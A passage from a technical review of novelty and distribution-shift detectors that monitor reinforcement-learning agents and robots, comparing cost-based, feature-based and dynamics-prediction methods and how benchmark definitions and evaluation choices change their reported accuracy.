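Asking for help at random half the time would avert roughly half the crashes, so the pure novelty score did worse than chance, possibly because the image just before a car hits a wall is mostly blank wall, which is easy to reconstruct. In the table, the reconstruction step added about two points at one setting and subtracted one at the other, and nearly all the benefit came from predicting collisions. The novelty score came from a separate model of the pixels, so features from a policy might have done better.

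Predicting harm has its own weakness, because the network that does it also learned from familiar data. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a foreign traffic sign that means stop but looks like a familiar one that means go. They address this by sampling several versions of the image, but acknowledge that the reconstruction network may itself behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. People who want every departure flagged can fairly reply that estimates of harm are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones the monitor has to assess.

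### Measuring the harm instead of predicting it

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid that problem by using the costs the robot actually incurs. They define an environment as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in training. Their training method produces a policy together with an upper bound on its expected cost under training conditions, which holds with 99% confidence in their experiments. The robot then runs n trials in the new conditions. Let τ be the amount by which its average cost exceeds the bound. If the expected cost had not risen, the probability of an average at least this high would be at most:

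p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

A robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs had a bound of 0.1, with each failed grasp counted as 1. If every grasp of a new object fails, τ is 0.9 and two trials bring p below 0.05. If 30% of grasps fail, τ is 0.2 and it takes 38 trials. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the real robot needed three attempts to detect the change.

Their clearest evidence about harmless changes comes from a simulated drone that avoids obstacles. They changed the number and placement of the obstacles, which left the policy's expected cost almost unchanged. Two standard scores based on the policy's output, its highest action probability and its highest logit, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based method flagged 0.1%. The gap may be partly due to badly placed thresholds, since both standard scores also exceeded their intended false-alarm rate on new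 environments from the training distribution.

The cost-based method can also detect changes that the features can't reflect. On a real drone, it detected strong wind from a fan, although the policy's only input was depth images, which don't show wind. The policy chose from a fixed set of prerecorded maneuvers, so a score based on its features or outputs couldn't have detected the wind.

The drawback is that the method can detect harm only after it has happened. That is tolerable for three failed grasps but not for three car crashes. Modest harm also takes a long time to confirm. When Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the real drone's obstacles, ten flights were not enough to reach their 95% confidence level. The method returns a third verdict, "unknown", in such cases.

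### One set of alarms under different definitions

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, show that the assessment of a detector depends strongly on how "unknown" is defined. Their strictest definition treats everything the agent did not meet in training as unknown. They call it perhaps the most appealing from a safety perspective, since the agent's behavior in known situations has already been observed, but it ignores the agent's ability to generalize. Looser definitions count a situation as known if it resembles training in some respect, such as individual states, dynamics or future reward.

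The experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The researchers made the box bigger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, started it near the table's edge, or made it slide by itself, and recorded 100 runs for each change. A run counted as critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimeters onto the table. The three detectors used the robot's physical state, not the agent's features. One measured nearest-neighbor distance, and the other two predicted what would happen next.

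Haider and colleagues first labeled every step in an altered environment as novel. The detectors scored well by this measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers then counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough that stopping the robot would prevent a critical drop. To find the deadline, they replayed each critical run and stopped the robot one step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened. The robot had to stop about 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. By this standard, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of critical drops on average, and they flagged 81% to 85% of the runs that had none.

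The published detection rates understate the detectors' performance a little. With the sliding box, stopping the robot could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical drops. The published rates match counts over all 68, so no detector could have scored above 40% there. Counting only preventable drops raises the best detector's average from 65% to about 78%.

The false-alarm rates need even more careful reading, because the environment had changed in every one of those runs. With the bigger box, the best detector flagged 47 of the 48 runs that had no critical drop. But the robot failed to deliver the box in at least 34 of those 48 runs, so most of the alarms would be correct if failed deliveries counted as well as critical drops.

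Average performance can also hide danger. With the heavier box, the robot still succeeded in 82 of 100 runs, but 30 runs included a critical drop, compared with none under normal conditions. A monitor that tracked only the success rate would be slow to detect this danger, which is a good reason to choose the cost function carefully before adopting a task-driven definition.

### Is silence about a new background a mistake?

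Suppose a robot enters a room with new wallpaper and its monitor raises no alarm. The definitions give different verdicts:

| What counts as novel | The robot works as well as before | The robot works worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from training | Missed detection | Missed detection |
| Higher expected cost | Correct silence | Missed detection |
| Harm that an alarm could prevent | Correct unless such harm follows | Correct unless such harm follows |

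A detector's benchmark score depends on whether harmless changes count as novel. Suppose four of ten new backgrounds impair the agent, and a detector flags exactly those four. It catches 40% of the novel backgrounds if all ten count, and 100% if only the harmful ones do. A detector that flags all ten is perfect if all ten count, but has a false-alarm rate of 100% if only the harmful ones do, because it flags all six harmless backgrounds. Anyone who reports an AUROC for a visual change should therefore also report the agent's return under that change.

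When the wallpaper changes, a monitor that reads the agent's features may give a low score for either of two reasons. The change may have left the embeddings where they were, in which case a policy without memory will act as before. Or it may have moved them close to embeddings from other familiar situations, in which case the agent may act as though it were somewhere else. With a simulator that can draw the same underlying state with both wallpapers, an experimenter could tell these cases apart by comparing the two embeddings and the two actions.

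## Do other inputs or richer features do better?

A monitor can score the raw observations, or the transition from one observation to the next, instead of the agent's learned features. Its scores then don't depend on which details the agent's training discarded. The most careful tests of these alternatives appeared in 2026.

### Two benchmarks without the agent's features

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in the spacecraft-landing task. Five anomalies alter the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or setting readings to zero, and the other four alter the simulation while the agent is flying. Mahalanobis distance on the raw state ranked sixth, with a mean AUROC of 0.649. PEDM ranked first, with 0.874. It uses a set of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its anomaly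 score is the distance from the actual next state to the closest of many sampled predictions.

That benchmark used a single trained agent. In a larger study in November, Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents in each of six environments and compared fifteen detectors. Before running any detector, they checked which anomalies they could make steadily more severe in every environment and found four: noisy readings, missing readings, an abrupt shift in all readings, and stuck controls. Across those four, Mahalanobis distance on states averaged 0.827 and PEDM averaged 0.917.

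The study's own detector, ACTI, compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another predicts the previous one. It averaged 0.958. A version with only the forward network did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

No detector in either study uses the agent's embedding as input, so neither study directly compares an agent's features with these alternatives. The comparison would be easiest in the November study's miniature version of Breakout, where the agent is a convolutional DQN. The detectors there received 128 numbers, computed from the pixels by a fixed random projection. Replacing those numbers with the DQN's penultimate-layer activations, and changing nothing else, would show which input works better.

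### How ordinary states hide a strange step

Suppose a cart moves one unit to the right with each action, and in training it visited every position from 0 to 10 equally often. Then a fault doubles each movement, so the cart goes through 0, 2, 4 and 6. It visited all of these positions in training, so a distance computed on positions stays as low as before. But a model that predicts a move of one unit each time is wrong by one unit at every step.

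Richer features don't help here, because a familiar observation gives a familiar embedding however much detail the network keeps.

The November study shows how large the difference can be. These AUROCs are averages over ten agents and five levels of severity:

| Environment and change | Mahalanobis on states | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, movements scaled up | 0.545 | 0.790 |
| Spacecraft, movements gradually scaled up | 0.533 | 0.729 |
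| Spacecraft, delayed readings | 0.504 | 0.733 |
| Spacecraft, some readings shuffled in time | 0.600 | 0.932 |
| Acrobot, movements scaled up | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Miniature Breakout, movements scaled up | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Breakout is the exception, possibly because each observation stacks four frames and so captures some motion. The Atari networks described earlier also receive four frames, so their features could reflect changed dynamics too. But in Breakout the experimenters could alter only the observations, not the game's full internal state, so the altered frames may just have looked odd.

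The size of the change matters as much as the choice of detector. In the July benchmark, PEDM's AUROC on scaled movements rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest tested. A single AUROC for "changed dynamics" therefore means little without the size of the change.

### Comparing each run with a clean twin

Mittag and colleagues call their correction for drifting scores matched-time evaluation. For every disturbed run, they also record a clean run with the same random seed. If a fault begins at step 167 of 500, they compare the disturbed run's score at step 300 with the clean run's score at the same step. The older practice compares scores after step 167 with those before it in the same run.

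Suppose a detector's score is always near 1 early in an episode and near 2 later, whether or not there is a fault. The before-and-after comparison gives an AUROC close to 1. But the twin also scores about 2 at step 300, so the matched-time AUROC is close to 0.5. Something like this happened in the July benchmark to a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under matched-time evaluation, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

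The problem is common. When Mittag and colleagues repeated their test on clean runs in November, eight of the fifteen detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, PEDM and ACTI, significantly separated later steps from earlier ones. The check also changed a conclusion about ACTI. Giving it access to the actions seemed to add 0.09 to its AUROC in a pilot with one agent and no twins, but added 0.01 with twins and ten agents per environment.

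Novelty scores computed from an agent's features need the same check. A critic's features have to reflect how much reward is still to come, which changes during an episode. Some episodes end early, so late situations may also be rarer in the reference set, and rarer situations get higher distances.

Comparing twins also has a limitation. A stuck engine may keep the craft in the air after its twin has landed, so the comparison at step 300 is partly between flying and sitting on the ground. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences deliberately, but this means a high AUROC doesn't show that the detector responded to the fault itself.

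A deployed monitor, which has no twin, can approximate one by subtracting the average clean score for each time step and dividing by its usual spread. In the November study, this raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.009 compared with a single correction for all steps, and triggered alarms about 16 steps earlier. Averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed alarms by four steps. Both methods would also work on a feature-based score, although the per-step correction needs a starting point to count from, and a robot that runs continuously has no natural one.

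### Two statistics in place of 794

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that detectors based on prediction error are unlikely to notice disturbances that cause the same error in every frame, such as dust on a camera lens, because a persistent error may hardly affect the change from one step to the next. Their detector, DEXTER, takes a short window of recent values for each observed variable and calculates 794 different statistics. An isolation forest then turns these statistics into a novelty score, based on how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest of the data.

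Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics to two. One is the window's mean. The other measures how close the latest value is to the earlier ones:

similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and s and σ are constants. The windows (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have a mean of 2. With s = 1.5 and σ² = 8, the steady window has a similarity of 1.5 and the jittery one 0.55.

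DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Averaging the AUROCs in the paper's tables gives:

| Anomaly | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Altered actions, masses or forces | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The averages in the last row obscure a clear weakness in DEEDEE. On Reacher, a simulated arm, PEDM reached at least 0.95 on four of the five severe changes, while DEEDEE stayed between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE's two statistics can match much heavier detectors on persistent noise, but they can't replace a dynamics model when the physics changes sharply. Aljaafari and colleagues also compared scores before and after the onset of the change within each episode, so drift may have inflated some of their figures.

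Computing the same two statistics on an agent's embedding would give a feature-based monitor some memory with very little extra computation. However, DEEDEE averages its scores over all variables, so a change confined to one of 512 features would barely affect the average. Using 50 principal components would reduce this dilution but could again discard the direction that matters.

### A latent space built for the monitor

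A designer can also keep Mahalanobis distance and change the features. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, by Saxena and Scheinker, does this for a simulated particle accelerator, where a trained policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets. The monitor has its own variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Training also pushes the compressed values toward a standard normal distribution.

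Saxena and Scheinker trained the VAE on 680,000 simulated beam profiles, each with 16,000 measurements. The VAE compresses each profile to three numbers. If the Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers exceeds a threshold, control passes from the policy to extremum seeking, a slower method that adjusts the magnets by trial and measurement and needs no model of the machine.

To test the idea, they moved one magnet by up to a meter, which never happened in training. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for ordinary beams and rose to about 5 or 6 for the largest movements. This is encouraging because the VAE saw only the beam, never the magnet's position. But they report no AUROC or false-alarm rate, and they leave testing the complete switching controller to future work.

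The threshold is also harder to choose than it looks from the plots. Under the assumed distribution, squared distances average 3 and about 11% of them exceed 6, so a cutoff of 6 would cause many false alarms if the plotted values are squared. If they are not squared, ordinary beams have larger distances than the assumed distribution predicts, and the threshold should be set from the scores of real clean data.

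Beam profiles are a favorable case because they contain little irrelevant information. A VAE trained on camera images has to use its few latent variables to encode whatever covers the most pixels, so it would probably respond to new wallpaper but could miss a coin.

*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses the VAE's reconstruction error instead of a distance. The VAE runs alongside a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, and the planner penalizes plans with high error. The robot therefore tends to avoid plans whose outcomes look unlike the training data, without a separate alarm.

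### Features that preserve distance

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measures nearest-neighbor distance in the output of a random network that is never trained on the task. It avoids the Q-network's hidden features because they change throughout training, have too many dimensions for a fast search, and may not preserve the relations between data points.

An ordinary random network could also map very different inputs to nearly the same output. To prevent this, each layer adds a limited correction g to its own input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g can change by at most a fraction α of any change in its input, then:

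(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

With α = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart end up between 5 and 15 units apart, and two different inputs can never coincide.

The guarantee no longer holds after the compression that makes the search fast. The compressed output has fewer than ten dimensions, while the states and actions of Hopper, one of the simulated robots in the tests, have 14 in total. No continuous map from 14 dimensions to nine or fewer can give every point a different output.

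The nearest-neighbor score still did well in the tests. In a toy problem, all the recorded actions were close to either −1 or 1. The score was low near the data and high elsewhere. Dropout gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere, an ensemble detected strange states but not strange actions, and a VAE classed the empty gap between the two clusters as familiar. On Hopper, the nearest-neighbor score detected action noise of size 0.1, which dropout and the ensemble missed.

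The extra computation slowed training modestly, from 31.5 epochs per second with a standard method to 28.8. But Zhang, Shao and colleagues used the score to make a critic's estimates more conservative while it learned from a fixed dataset, and they tested it on robot tasks without camera images. On images, preserving input distance means preserving pixel distance, which is a poor guide to how much a change matters.

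### Training the agent to reconstruct or predict

An auxiliary objective gives the agent's own network a reason to keep more information. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network has an extra output for a second task and the errors on that task also adjust the shared layers:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × auxiliary loss

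The second task might be to reconstruct the image or to predict the next one, and λ sets how much it counts.

This works best for properties that varied in training. A network that has to redraw the billboards must encode their colors. But if the road was always gray, the part of the network that draws the image can learn to paint every road gray, so the embedding needn't contain the road's color. Similarly, the network could always draw CoinRun's coin next to the end wall, so the embedding might have no separate feature for the coin. The reconstruction would then be wrong when the coin moved, so it makes sense to monitor the reconstruction error as well as the embedding. However, a few wrong pixels add little to the total error.

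Most of the evidence on auxiliary objectives concerns policy performance rather than novelty detection. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations, some with a second task. Under changed conditions, learning to generate video raised performance from 77.96% to 81.22%. Most of the gain came with new camera viewpoints, and there was none when the robot or layout changed. Predicting the effects of actions helped marginally, and inferring which action had been taken slightly reduced performance. Under familiar conditions, the extra tasks took capacity away from the policy, though training in stages could avoid some of this interference.

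Predictions can also serve directly as the novelty score. The world-model detector of Zollicoffer and colleagues, which had far fewer false alarms than an ensemble on Atari, predicts the world model's internal state both with and without the current image. If the game is behaving normally, the image should add little information. The alarm threshold comes from a third prediction, which starts from the model's initial memory and should normally be the least accurate. The detector reports novelty when the prediction from recent memory becomes less accurate than the one from initial memory. The threshold doesn't have to be set by hand, but an agent without a world model would need one trained.

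*Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) leaves an image classifier's original features unchanged and trains a second network to capture information they omit. The second network gives the most weight to components that least resemble the features used for classification. A monitor could do the same for a trained policy without affecting how the agent acts. But it would collect information the policy doesn't use, so many of its alarms would be about background changes that don't matter to the task.

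### Earlier layers and pretrained encoders

Reading an earlier layer requires no new training. Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers lost information about irrelevant properties gradually from layer to layer, so an earlier layer should give a monitor more information. But in the Atari network, the last convolutional layer has 3,136 activations, and their covariance matrix has about 4.9 million distinct entries to estimate, roughly 37 times as many as for the penultimate layer.

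Averaging each of that layer's 64 channels over its 49 image positions would leave only 64 numbers. The averages would not show where anything is, so they might barely change if an obstacle moved from the roadside into the lane. Without averaging, a familiar object in a slightly new position can look novel, which adds another kind of false alarm.

A pretrained encoder is a vision network trained on a large collection of images before being used for control. Its training did not teach it to ignore coins or brake lights just because one agent could earn its reward without them. But it also encodes wallpaper, lighting and tablecloths, and running it on every frame may take far more computation than running the policy.

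*ActProbe* (2026) reports that the deep features of large robot policies built on pretrained networks mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behavior, which makes it hard for a small detector to learn from them and to transfer to new tasks. Its detector instead uses two numbers computed from the robot's planned actions. This avoids many alarms caused by scenery, but it may miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing.

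*SAFE* (2025) tests a type of score described earlier, the distance from successful runs minus the distance from failed ones. This still requires a collection of failed runs, but the subtraction might also cancel some of the effect of changes in scenery. Suppose the squared distances are 9 from successful runs and 25 from failed ones, for a score of −16. If a new tablecloth moves the embedding by 4 units in a direction unrelated to either group, both squared distances rise by 16 and the score stays at −16.

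### Adding the raw observation

The helpers in YRC-Bench usually did better when they also received the raw observation, but they trained under the test conditions. A novelty detector has to combine the pixels and the features without training under those conditions.

Joining the pixels and the embedding into one long vector works badly. An Atari observation has about 55 times as many pixel values as the embedding has entries. If each number is scaled to the same variance, the embedding accounts for less than 2% of the average squared distance, so the result is essentially a pixel detector. Scoring the two separately, each with its own threshold, avoids this.

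Adding a second score doesn't always help. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues combined ACTI with a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, hoping to catch agents that had entered unfamiliar situations where each step was still predictable. The AUROC did not improve, and alarms came almost five steps later. This may be partly because the two scores were weighted equally, although the distance score was much weaker on its own (0.862).

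Raising an alarm when either score is high would flag every new wallpaper, because the pixels change even when the agent's behavior doesn't. Requiring both scores to be high would prevent those alarms, but it would also miss anything the features fail to represent, and catching such things is the main reason to add the pixels. A designer could instead respond to the two scores differently, for example by slowing the robot when only the pixel score is high and stopping it when both are.
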